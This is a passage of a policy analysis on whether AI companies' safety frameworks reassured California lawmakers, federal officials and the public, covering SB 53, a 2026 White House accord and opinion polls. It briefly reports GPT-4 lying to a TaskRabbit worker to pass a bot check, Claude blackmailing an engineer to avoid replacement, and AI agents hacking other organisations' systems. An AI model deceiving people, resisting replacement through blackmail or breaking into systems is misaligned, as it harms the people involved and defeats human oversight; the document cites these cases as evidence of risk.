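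In finding (l), the Legislature relied on the fact that major developers publish safety frameworks, not on any particular promise in them. Major developers still publish frameworks, so a company weakening its own, as Anthropic did in February 2026, does not make the citation outdated.

### What lawmakers use the citations for

To compare finding (l) with other documents, an analyst can sort citations of company safety work by what the author uses them to argue.

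| Code | When to use it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason not to act | The author argues that a rule is unnecessary, or can wait, because companies already take the precaution | "Developers already test for bioweapons, so the state need not require it." |
| Model for a rule | The author wants the law to require what companies do voluntarily, or an improved version of it | "Every developer should have to publish a framework, as some already do." |
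| Evidence of danger | The author uses a company's own findings to show that the risk is serious | "The company's tests show that its model can help a novice." |

The analyst should code the whole argument, because recording only half of finding (l) would be misleading. A passage that only names a framework gets no code, and one that makes two arguments can get two. The analyst should also record who is speaking, since official papers often reprint letters from companies and campaigners. As with outdated citations, two people should code each passage separately.

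Only the first code suggests reassurance, because it applies when an author would forgo a precaution because of the companies' work. An author who cites company research as evidence of danger has probably become more worried. Citing company practice as a model for a rule is ambiguous, since a lawmaker who copies that practice may be settling for less than they would otherwise have demanded.

Three documents from 2024 that opposed SB 1047 or explained its veto had nothing to code, because they do not contain the argument that the companies' own safety work made the bill unnecessary. They are a letter of 7 August to Wiener from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), a letter of 19 August to the speaker of the State Assembly from Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), and the veto message.

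If anything, the letters argue that AI safety work was not good enough to build a law on. Lofgren told Wiener that SB 1047 relied on guidance that industry and a federal standards agency had not yet produced. In the second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Lofgren also saw little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and wanted lawmakers to focus on harms such as discrimination and faked sexual images. She may have underestimated the catastrophic risk, but nothing in her letter suggests that a company had persuaded her it was low.

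The documents behind SB 53 contain six relevant citations, counting those that appear in both committee analyses once.

| Document | Company safety work cited | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Committee analyses | OpenAI's report that GPT-4 tried to hire a person to get past a test meant to block bots | Evidence of danger |
| Committee analyses | Anthropic's report that Claude tried to avoid replacement by blackmail | Evidence of danger |
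| Committee analysis, September | Companies' reports on their models, which vary widely in detail | Model for a rule |
| Wiener's press release | Voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Model for a rule |
| Wiener's press release | Companies' own reports of rising capabilities | Evidence of danger |
| Finding (l) | Published safety frameworks | Model for a rule |

The first two come from system cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's abilities, limits and test results. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it was a person with impaired vision who needed help with the images. In Anthropic's experiment, researchers let Claude learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The committee's July analysis says that Claude then blackmailed him, while the September one says only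 that Claude indicated an intention to. In both, the committee uses the companies' safety research to show that AI might escape human control, but acknowledges that experts disagree about the size of that risk.

The September analysis also comes close to describing unwarranted reassurance when it says that some companies' reports are much fuller than others', which can give a "false impression" that some models are inherently safer. The committee offers no evidence that anyone has formed this impression, but it wants the law to require summaries of risk assessments from every large developer.

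*What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, contains both of the last two kinds of citation. It quotes the working group's finding that the companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps", then explains that SB 53 turns their voluntary commitments into law. Wiener had answered the opposite argument when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, calling the labs' commitments "admirable" but "not enforceable" (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

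### Why a raw count misleads

Counting how often lawmakers mention company safety work can be a misleading way to measure reassurance. The three documents from 2024 contain no such mentions, while those behind SB 53 contain six. By this measure, the people who regulated the companies were more reassured than the people who stopped an earlier attempt to do so.

Searching for particular phrases can also mislead. The veto message contains the words "false sense of security", but Newsom feared that SB 1047 itself would make the public too calm about smaller models. A search of the September analysis for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leads to a letter in which Anthropic supports the bill. That letter is the company's message to lawmakers, so it isn't evidence of the committee's own opinion.

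CCIA's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), a letter from a group of industry bodies, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 after noting that many of their members supported the voluntary safety commitments several AI companies had made at the White House in 2023. Of the California papers, this letter comes closest to presenting such commitments as a reason not to act, though it comes from industry and not from a lawmaker. The coalition also said it could support a different bill in 2025, so it was not arguing that voluntary commitments would always be enough.

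In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi cites the White House commitments in support of SB 1047. He worked for Encode Justice, a youth campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, and was answering the eight members of Congress, who had implied that developers could not yet do the testing the bill required. Gandhi replied that many of the leading labs had already agreed to do it. Bengio and colleagues also pointed out that large developers had already committed to many of the bill's measures. A raw count would add all three documents together.

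The total number of citations also depends on how many frameworks exist. More companies had published frameworks by the time lawmakers debated SB 53, so a legislator whose opinions never changed might have cited them more often in 2025.

A better measure is the share of lawmakers' coded citations that give a reason not to act. In the California documents, none of the six do, but this is weak evidence. Even if one in five of lawmakers' citations gave a reason not to act, six independent citations would include none about 26% of the time. The sample is also unusual because most of the documents concern a bill that succeeded. Legislators who thought the companies had the problem under control may have blocked other bills in private, or never written one.

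### Did the frameworks lead to a weaker law?

The frameworks may still have done harm. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow rules they have written themselves. A company therefore has less to comply with if it promises less, and the possibility of a fine gives it a reason to do so. It can also weaken an existing promise, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If legislators had never seen a company framework, they might have considered what a safe developer should do and required that by law.

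The best example is SB 53's omission of SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Anthropic's framework still contained a similar promise when SB 53 passed, though the company weakened the promise five months later. If lawmakers left out the ban because they thought such promises made it unnecessary, reassurance led them to drop a precaution. But this reason does not appear in any of the documents.

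The order of events also counts against the theory. When the Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, companies had been publishing frameworks for almost a year, and sixteen had promised at Seoul to have one. Legislators who knew about these promises, and whose supporters kept mentioning them, still voted for audits and a ban. The existence of frameworks alone did not produce a weak bill, though they may have done more to shape the law in 2025, when there were more of them.

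The companies' safety frameworks may even have helped California to pass a law at all. In 2024 Lofgren could argue that the necessary science was too immature. In 2025 it was harder to say that a developer could not write a safety framework, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one. In a letter printed in the committee's September analysis, Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other companies already did. It added that, without the law, labs might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

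Anthropic's support is better evidence that the bill could pass than that it was strong. A company has little to lose from a law that requires what it already does, and it gains if rivals have to do the same. Some industry groups still opposed the bill even though companies already had frameworks. In September 2025 the committee listed the California Chamber of Commerce and three other groups as opposed to SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further, and five more business groups as opposed outright.

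SB 53 is weak compared with SB 1047, which would have required much more but never became law. It still added a precaution, because before September 2025 California law did not require these companies to publish a framework or follow it. If Newsom would have vetoed anything much stronger, the alternative to SB 53 was probably no law.

The duties that survived in SB 53 are weak evidence about whether company frameworks made lawmakers think that rules were unnecessary. If they had, the missing duties would probably be ones that companies already performed voluntarily. Mostly the reverse happened. SB 53 kept publication and risk assessments, which several companies already did, and left out mandatory audits, the state board and the checks on customers of computing clusters. This suggests that voluntary practice limited what lawmakers required, which went little further than what the leading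 companies already did. But lobbying would produce the same pattern, because companies have most reason to fight the duties that would require something new of them.

The documents point to lobbying as the likelier explanation for the changes made to Wiener's bill during the summer of 2025. The committee says that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and its examples include the loss of the audits, the smaller fine and the confidentiality of internal risk assessments. The working group's advice cannot explain the loss of the audits, which the committee says were in line with the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The committee's list does not include any new safety framework either. The committee also prints a joint letter in which the Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complain about trade secrets, paperwork errors and the exemption for smaller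 companies, but do not say that voluntary frameworks are sufficient.

The veto probably explains much of the earlier drop from SB 1047 to SB 53. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and Newsom had appointed the group whose recommendations SB 53 adopted. However, Newsom's stated reasons for the veto are an imperfect guide to what he would accept. He had criticised SB 1047 for concentrating on the largest models, but SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. The Department of Technology's yearly review of these definitions may have satisfied him, or he may have cared more about the burden on companies than the veto message suggests.

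Fear of losing the industry could have influenced both the veto and the later cuts. House Science Committee Democrats published Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as Meta had recently withheld some from Europe. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. Gandhi replied that leaving would not help them, since SB 1047 applied to any company doing business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy. A politician who feared losing these companies, rightly or not, could have weakened the law without becoming less worried about AI.

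To show that company frameworks weakened SB 53, an analyst would need a document in which a lawmaker or adviser justifies dropping a specific requirement because companies already meet it. For example, they might argue that audits are unnecessary because the labs already hire outside testers. The most promising sources are drafting notes and letters from the weeks when lawmakers removed the audit requirement. Without such a document, the known opposition to the bill better explains why it was weakened.

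### New York and the European Union

New York legislators could read the same company frameworks as California's, so their choices are a useful comparison. In 2025 they passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which also required safety frameworks. The committee compared the two bills in its September analysis, while New York's was awaiting a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul. New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California's, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. It also protected contractors who reported dangers, a protection California had dropped from its own bill. However, only California's bill required a public report for each new model.

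If the frameworks reassured legislators in Sacramento enough to make them accept weak penalties, it is odd that they did not do the same in Albany. But negotiations with Governor Hochul later changed the terms that New York's legislators had passed. In California, too, public documents suggest that the governor influenced the outcome more than the frameworks did. An analyst could test this further by coding the documents behind the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with the same rules used for California.

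The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and regulators can consider other criteria too. A company can show that it meets its duties under the Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes writing a safety framework. Senator Scott Wiener's office says companies make the Act's required disclosures privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires less detailed public ones.

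The difference affects who might be wrongly reassured. A European regulator sees more of the evidence and can more easily notice when a framework commits a company to less than it seems to, but the public has to trust the regulator. In California anyone can read the framework, but the details that would show whether it works may be redacted, and the state receives only a summary of the risks from models a company uses internally. So a Californian who feels safer because the law requires a framework has to judge it largely by the company's own account.

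## The White House accord of September 2026: reassurance in the text of a policy document

The duties that California's lawmakers cut from SB 53 included outside audits. On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after SB 53 became law, the leaders of six companies told President Donald Trump that they would bring in outside auditors voluntarily. They and Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House published as its Accord on Super Intelligence. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, counts 308 words in the accord, which is short enough for an analyst to examine every sentence.

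### What the signatories promised

ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed on four "layers of controls and audits" for any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

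1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as it wants, during training and after release. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
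4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord leaves much to each company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Its text does not define "independent", and none of its four layers involves publishing what the auditors find. When Anthropic's framework requires outside review, it is stricter on both of these last two points.

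The accord states no penalty for a company that ignores it. When asked whether it was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied at a hearing the next day that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can punish deceptive business practices, so a company that lied to its customers about having an auditor might still be in trouble. But that power comes from existing law, and the vaguer a promise is, the harder it is to prove that a company broke it.

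AI Central argues that every signatory already operated all four layers. If so, the accord did not change the companies' precautions, and the signing gives people hardly any reason to think the risk has fallen. But the post doesn't document the claim company by company, and hiring outsiders to test a model is different from letting them check whether the company's internal controls work. The accord may also make it more embarrassing for a company to drop precautions it already takes. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

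### Five questions for each clause

To measure how reassuring a policy document is meant to be, an analyst can first mark its safety claims. A safety claim is any passage that describes a measure against a danger, or how serious or well controlled the danger is. For each claim, the analyst records who must act, whether the wording makes the action mandatory, whether the text includes a consequence for failure, whether it cites evidence, and whether it mentions uncertainty.

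The table applies these questions to three clauses of the accord and, for contrast, to a passage from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the passage, the experts warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before a model's release.

| Passage | Who must act | Does the verb bind? | Consequence | Evidence | Uncertainty |
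|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord: an outside auditor assesses the controls | Each company | No ("should") | None | None | None |
| Accord: the four layers will give the public confidence | Nobody | No, it is a prediction | None | None | None |
| Accord: the companies "are committed to doing this" | The six companies | Morally, in Trump's view | None | None | None |
| Safety report: tests could miss dangerous abilities | Nobody | No | None | Published research | Admitted |

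The auditor clause at least describes an action, and an outsider could later ask whether a company had hired an auditor. It also implies some doubt, because controls that were certain to work would not need an audit. But the signatories do not mention that an audit might miss something, which is the problem Bengio and his colleagues describe.

In the clause on confidence, the signatories predict that the four layers will assure each company, its customers and the public that the technology is "operating as intended". They give no reason to expect this. The accord doesn't mention that several of the signatories' own models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, although its first layer includes stopping models from hacking. "As intended" is also a narrower standard than "safe", since a model that helps a terrorist because its developer never trained it to refuse may be operating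 as intended.

The third clause is the firmest because the companies commit to the controls whether or not the law requires them. The sentence before it, that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", expresses uncertainty about future legislation, not safety.

The Frontier Act, by contrast, specifies who must act, what they must do and what happens if they don't. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require audits of AI developers, let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and allow civil or criminal penalties.

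The analyst has to work from the original document because press reports describe it differently. ANI says the accord "mandates" the four layers, while Business Standard says it "asks" companies to adopt them. An analyst who coded only the ANI report would record a binding duty that the accord does not contain.

### Counting bare assurances

The passages most likely to produce unwarranted reassurance are confident claims of safety that carry neither duty nor evidence. They can be called bare assurances. A safety claim counts as one if it presents a danger as under control, or predicts that it will be, while admitting no uncertainty, imposing no binding duty and citing no evidence. The indicator is their share of all safety claims:

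share of bare assurances = bare assurances ÷ all safety claims

The accord contains about eight safety claims: the opening call for robust controls, the four layers, the prediction about confidence, the plan to set standards and the closing commitment. Only the prediction is clearly a bare assurance, so the share of bare assurances is one in eight. A second reader might also count the closing commitment, where the signatories call the controls critical to "a safe future for everyone", which would raise the share to one in four. The first reader could object that calling a measure critical is different from saying it will be enough. The share for one short document means little when a single disagreement can double it.

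The phrase "to ensure" needs its own rule because some form of "ensure" appears at least five times in the accord. A company that adopts controls "to ensure" that its models do not hack is stating the controls' purpose, not claiming that they succeed. A promise should therefore not be classified as a bare assurance just because it contains the phrase.

The count becomes more useful across a series of similar documents. Suppose bare assurances make up four of the 40 safety claims in the White House's AI papers one year, and 15 of 50 the next. The share has risen from 10% to 30%, and officials have become more willing to offer comfort without support. The analyst should also count confident warnings of danger that carry no evidence. If those have grown just as fast, officials may only be writing more loosely. And if the evidence that AI is safe has improved, the claims might be justified even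 though officials cited no evidence for them.

### Reactions in Washington

At least one signatory wanted the accord to reassure people. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post by Zuckerberg saying that the companies' commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

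Reassurance would affect regulation most if the president and members of Congress felt it. Of the officials whose remarks appeared in the press, Trump came closest to using the companies' promises as a reason not to legislate. After lunch with the executives, he told reporters that there was widespread agreement on "self-regulation" and that "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI (Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who was also at the lunch, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). He had called for voluntary commitments in place of the mandatory safeguards that other members wanted (Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*).

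Neither man says in these accounts that the accord's controls would make frontier AI safe enough to leave without a law. This is only weak evidence that no member of Congress has said it, because a few news stories cover little of what 535 members say. The *Congressional Record*, the official transcript of debates, would be a better place to look. One passage to check is the Republican objection that blocked an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. Belmore (2026) reported the objection on 1 October in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, so the objector had a chance to cite the accord.

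Many members of Congress rejected the accord at once. Among Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Representative Yvette Clarke complained of "another closed-door meeting". Krishnan reports that Senator Andy Kim said at the hearing on 30 September that voluntary measures would not be enough to protect critical infrastructure. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, argued there for a law making companies liable for the damage their AI agents do. He had set out the plan in *The Washington Post* on the day of the signing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

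Most of these critics had wanted regulation before the accord, so their reaction is weak evidence of what undecided colleagues thought. Later events are more informative. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that by early December several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, some with support from both parties. Their provisions included independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting, which would make voluntary practices compulsory. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that favours compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier. She has an interest in sounding hopeful, but the bills are evidence that doesn't depend on her opinion.

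On 30 November Amodei, who had signed the accord, went further than its text and proposed a law that would require risk assessments and independent tests and let the government block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, thought even these proposals were insufficient.

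Officials could also point to the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force set up soon after the signing, and argue that Congress should wait for its findings. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), its job includes considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. One of its vice-chairs, the FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that shut out competitors. He resists new rules because he is suspicious of the companies, so it would be a mistake to count him as reassured by their safety work. If a member of Congress cited the task force as a reason for delay, the analyst would need to record whether the member expected it to find the risk low or to enforce the law.

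### A decision already taken

The administration held this stance before the accord. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal that existed by July and called for no new regulatory bodies and for federal policy to override state AI laws. On 13 September Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the next day Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes Johnson as largely deferring to the White House.

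Their stated reasons were growth and rivalry with China. On 28 September Johnson said that if Congress moved to "hyper-regulate" AI, "we'll lose the race to China" (The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*). On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said there was no second place in the race with China.

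Congress was deadlocked before the accord as well. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, and a single objection is enough to block a bill under that procedure. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and proposed a committee to study it. Hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not manage even to introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

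The accord cannot have caused positions that people held before it existed. Trump may not have been reassured in the sense used here, since he thinks the danger is a hoax and so had no high estimate of the risk to lower. More likely, the text justified a decision he had already made. It also gave him an answer to executives who had spent September asking for more oversight.

The accord came too late to create this position, but it could still have helped to preserve it. Pressure for a law was growing in September, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had said that the meeting would be "an utter failure" unless it discussed real guardrails. If the meeting had produced nothing, the White House might have had to make concessions. The people to study are therefore the members of Congress who were undecided or already supported a bill. Hawley, at least, did not change his position.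 An analyst could check others by listing the sponsors of each AI bill on 28 September, then seeing who withdrew or called for delay and whether they gave the accord or China as the reason.

### Limits of measuring a text

Much of the contrast between the accord and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from the type of document each one is. Drafters of a voluntary declaration write "should" because they have no power to write "shall", and they rarely add footnotes. Scientists reviewing the evidence routinely cite their sources and admit uncertainty, but they can't impose legal duties. A fairer comparison for the accord would be the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023.

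Signatories also write such documents to persuade, so the wording is better evidence of what they wanted readers to believe than of what readers came to believe. On the day of the accord, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on television that companies needed to make confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". A drafter who shared that aim and knew how analysts counted bare assurances could lower the count by adding a "may" or a footnote, without making the document more accurate.

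The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed the same day as the accord, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. This makes comparable documents harder to find, because an analyst who searches only for the old term will miss some of the later ones. The analyst could also mistake the change of vocabulary for a change in what officials claim about safety.

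## American opinion polls from 2023 to 2026

If confident claims about safety relieve people's anxiety, as Sam Altman hoped, pollsters should be able to measure that relief. They have asked Americans about AI many times since 2023, but most of the questions they have repeated word for word are about trust in business or government, and few are about catastrophe.

### Trust in businesses that use AI

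Gallup and Bentley University have asked American adults the same question every year since 2023: "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Fox News (2023) reported this wording and the first year's results, in which 21% said a lot or some, 41% not much and 38% not at all.

| Year | Sample | Trust businesses a lot or some |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,458 adults, 8–15 May | 21% |
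| 2024 | 5,835 adults | Between 21% and 27% |
| 2025 | 3,007 adults, 5–12 May | 31% |
| 2026 | 3,270 adults, 4–11 May | 27% |

The range for 2024 is an inference from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports gradual improvement over the two years to 2025 and a 2026 figure higher than those for 2023 and 2024. The last two samples each had about 3,000 people, so chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than three points, and the fall in 2026 is probably real, though small.

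Trust in businesses rose ten points from 2023 to 2025. Companies began publishing safety frameworks four months after the 2023 survey, and more had done so by 2025. But trust then fell four points in a year when California made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, so the earlier rise is weak evidence that the frameworks reassured people. Even at its peak in 2025, trust was limited. Gallup found that only 3% of respondents trusted businesses "a lot", while 28% trusted them "some".

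A change in how Americans feel about business in general would explain both the rise and the fall in trust in how businesses use AI. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 61% saw businesses as a positive force in people's lives, down from 65% the year before. That share had risen steadily for four years before the drop. Trust in how businesses use AI rose over much of the same period, then also fell four points in 2026.

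Another possible cause is familiarity. In 2023 Bentley-Gallup suggested that people distrusted businesses partly because they knew little about AI. A year later, in Bentley-Gallup's *New report shows public desire for businesses to speak out*, Gallup's Stephanie Marken linked growing familiarity to falling concern about harm. Since then, the share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI has risen from 64% to 70%. Yet the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation.

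Opinion shifted most among adults under 30. Their trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Gallup's data do not show that one change caused the other, but for young job seekers, the prospect of fewer jobs is a more immediate reason to distrust businesses than anything in a safety framework.

### The party reversal

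Pew Research Center asks people how much confidence they have in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly" and in the government to regulate AI effectively. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the 2024 survey reached 5,410 adults between 12 and 18 August. Pew asked again between 17 and 23 February 2026. The table shows the shares with little or no confidence, as reported in Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Each party's figure includes people who lean towards it.

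| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies: all adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| Companies: Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Companies: Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| Government: all adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| Government: Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Government: Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |

Republicans became more confident in the companies and Democrats less, but the first row alone shows no change. If the two groups are about equal in size, a fall of seven points and a rise of six average out to a fall of half a point, which is too small to show up in rounded figures.

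Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. Between the two, Democrats' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell sharply while Republicans' confidence grew, and each party's view of the companies moved in the same direction as its view of the government. Company safety work does not explain this well, because members of both parties could read the same safety frameworks, and nothing in them would make a Democrat think less of federal regulators. More likely, many people answered both questions partly according to who was in power.

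Politics does not fully explain the changes in trust. The polling firm Morning Consult measures net trust in AI brands by subtracting the share of people who distrust a brand from the share who trust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) shows that average net trust among Democrats peaked above 12 points in October 2025, nine months into Trump's term, then fell to 7.4 by April 2026. If Democrats had only been reacting to the change of president, they would probably have turned against the companies sooner. Laughlin connects the wider drop in trust with bad news in late 2025 about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on mental health and privacy. Republicans' net trust stayed near 18 points, but Gallup found that their trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35% between May 2025 and May 2026. Their confidence may have jumped when Trump took office and slipped afterwards,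 which would also fit the Pew figures.

An analyst trying to detect the effect of company safety work should therefore look for concern falling in both parties at about the same time, because politics would likely lower concern only among the president's supporters.

### What the questions leave out

Gallup's question is about "businesses", so a respondent might be thinking of a bank that uses AI to assess loans or a shop that uses it to answer complaints. Pew's wording groups companies that develop AI with those that only use it. A person who trusts a bank to check its software can still believe that a frontier developer is about to build something it can't control.

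Questions about the pace of AI are also vague, because the answers don't show which risks people have in mind. In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, in the Los Angeles Times, includes interviews on the subject. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *The Terminator*, but his main fear was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, thought AI might make people lazy and weaken personal connections, though its speed did not bother her. Even if a safety framework convinced Theusch that AI would never escape human control, he could still say that AI was moving too fast.

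A few pollsters ask about catastrophe, but the results depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In May, Morning Consult had shown 1,048 adults a list of statements about AI companies, and only 20% agreed that there was "a real risk their products will cause the end of human civilization".

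Some of that gap may reflect a frightening summer, but most of it probably comes from how the questions were worded. Quinnipiac asked people whether a possibility concerned them, while Morning Consult asked whether they thought the risk was real. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly say yes to Quinnipiac and no to Morning Consult. An analyst could therefore use one poll to argue that the public is terrified and the other to argue that it is complacent, even if no one had changed their mind.

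Neither answer is a probability, so neither can be compared directly with supported risk. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is closer to what is needed because it covered advanced AI specifically, including timelines and probabilities. It surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which published the results, campaigns on AI risk, so an analyst should check that the wording does not lead respondents towards its position. If a neutral pollster asked every year for the percentage chance of a clearly described catastrophe, the answers would be a better indicator of reassurance than any of the long-running polls on trust.

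### Is Anthropic trusted more than its rivals?

If safety work wins public trust, the company best known for it should be the most trusted. Morning Consult asks Americans whether they trust each AI brand "to do the right thing". The table combines responses from March and April 2026. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes people who said they did not know or had no opinion.

| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | Don't know or no opinion | Trust among those with an opinion |
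|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

Among people with an opinion, Anthropic does better than OpenAI and Meta but worse than Google. Across all adults, its net trust is 8 points, about the same as OpenAI's 9 and far below Gemini's 23.

Even Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is doubtful, because only about a quarter of Americans have an opinion of Anthropic. Laughlin notes that for any brand, people who do not use AI are roughly 20 points more likely to have no opinion. The people who judge Anthropic are therefore probably keener on AI than the people who judge OpenAI, which would raise Anthropic's score regardless of what it did about safety. Morning Consult also interviews only 700 to 5,000 people per brand each month. With 700, the seven-point lead among people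 with an opinion would be only slightly larger than chance could produce.

The trust measured in these answers may have little to do with safety. Americans' net trust in ChatGPT is 18 points, twice the figure for its maker, OpenAI. The same safety framework covers both, so the extra trust must come from something else, most likely people's experience of the chatbot. Trust in Google may similarly reflect goodwill that its search engine earned in the decades before Google released Gemini.

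Changes in trust over time are no more helpful. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's net trust rose by 1.4 points and OpenAI's fell by 2.2. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause during that year, which might have lowered its score if many people had been relying on the pledge. But 73% of adults had no opinion of the company, so few had probably heard of the pledge.

Anthropic's chief executive is even less familiar. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found in early October that 83% of Americans did not know who Dario Amodei was, although he had called for slower AI development weeks earlier. 6% had a favourable opinion of him and 12% an unfavourable one, while 65% were unfamiliar with Altman. Safety work can hardly have reassured these people through the reputation of a company and a man they know nothing about, though it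 might still reach them indirectly, through a journalist or a senator who tells them that the companies have the problem under control.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed break-ins by AI agents. If Americans were paying attention, their concern should have risen, and pollsters could test whether it did. The accord of 29 September then gave Americans a possible reason to worry less.

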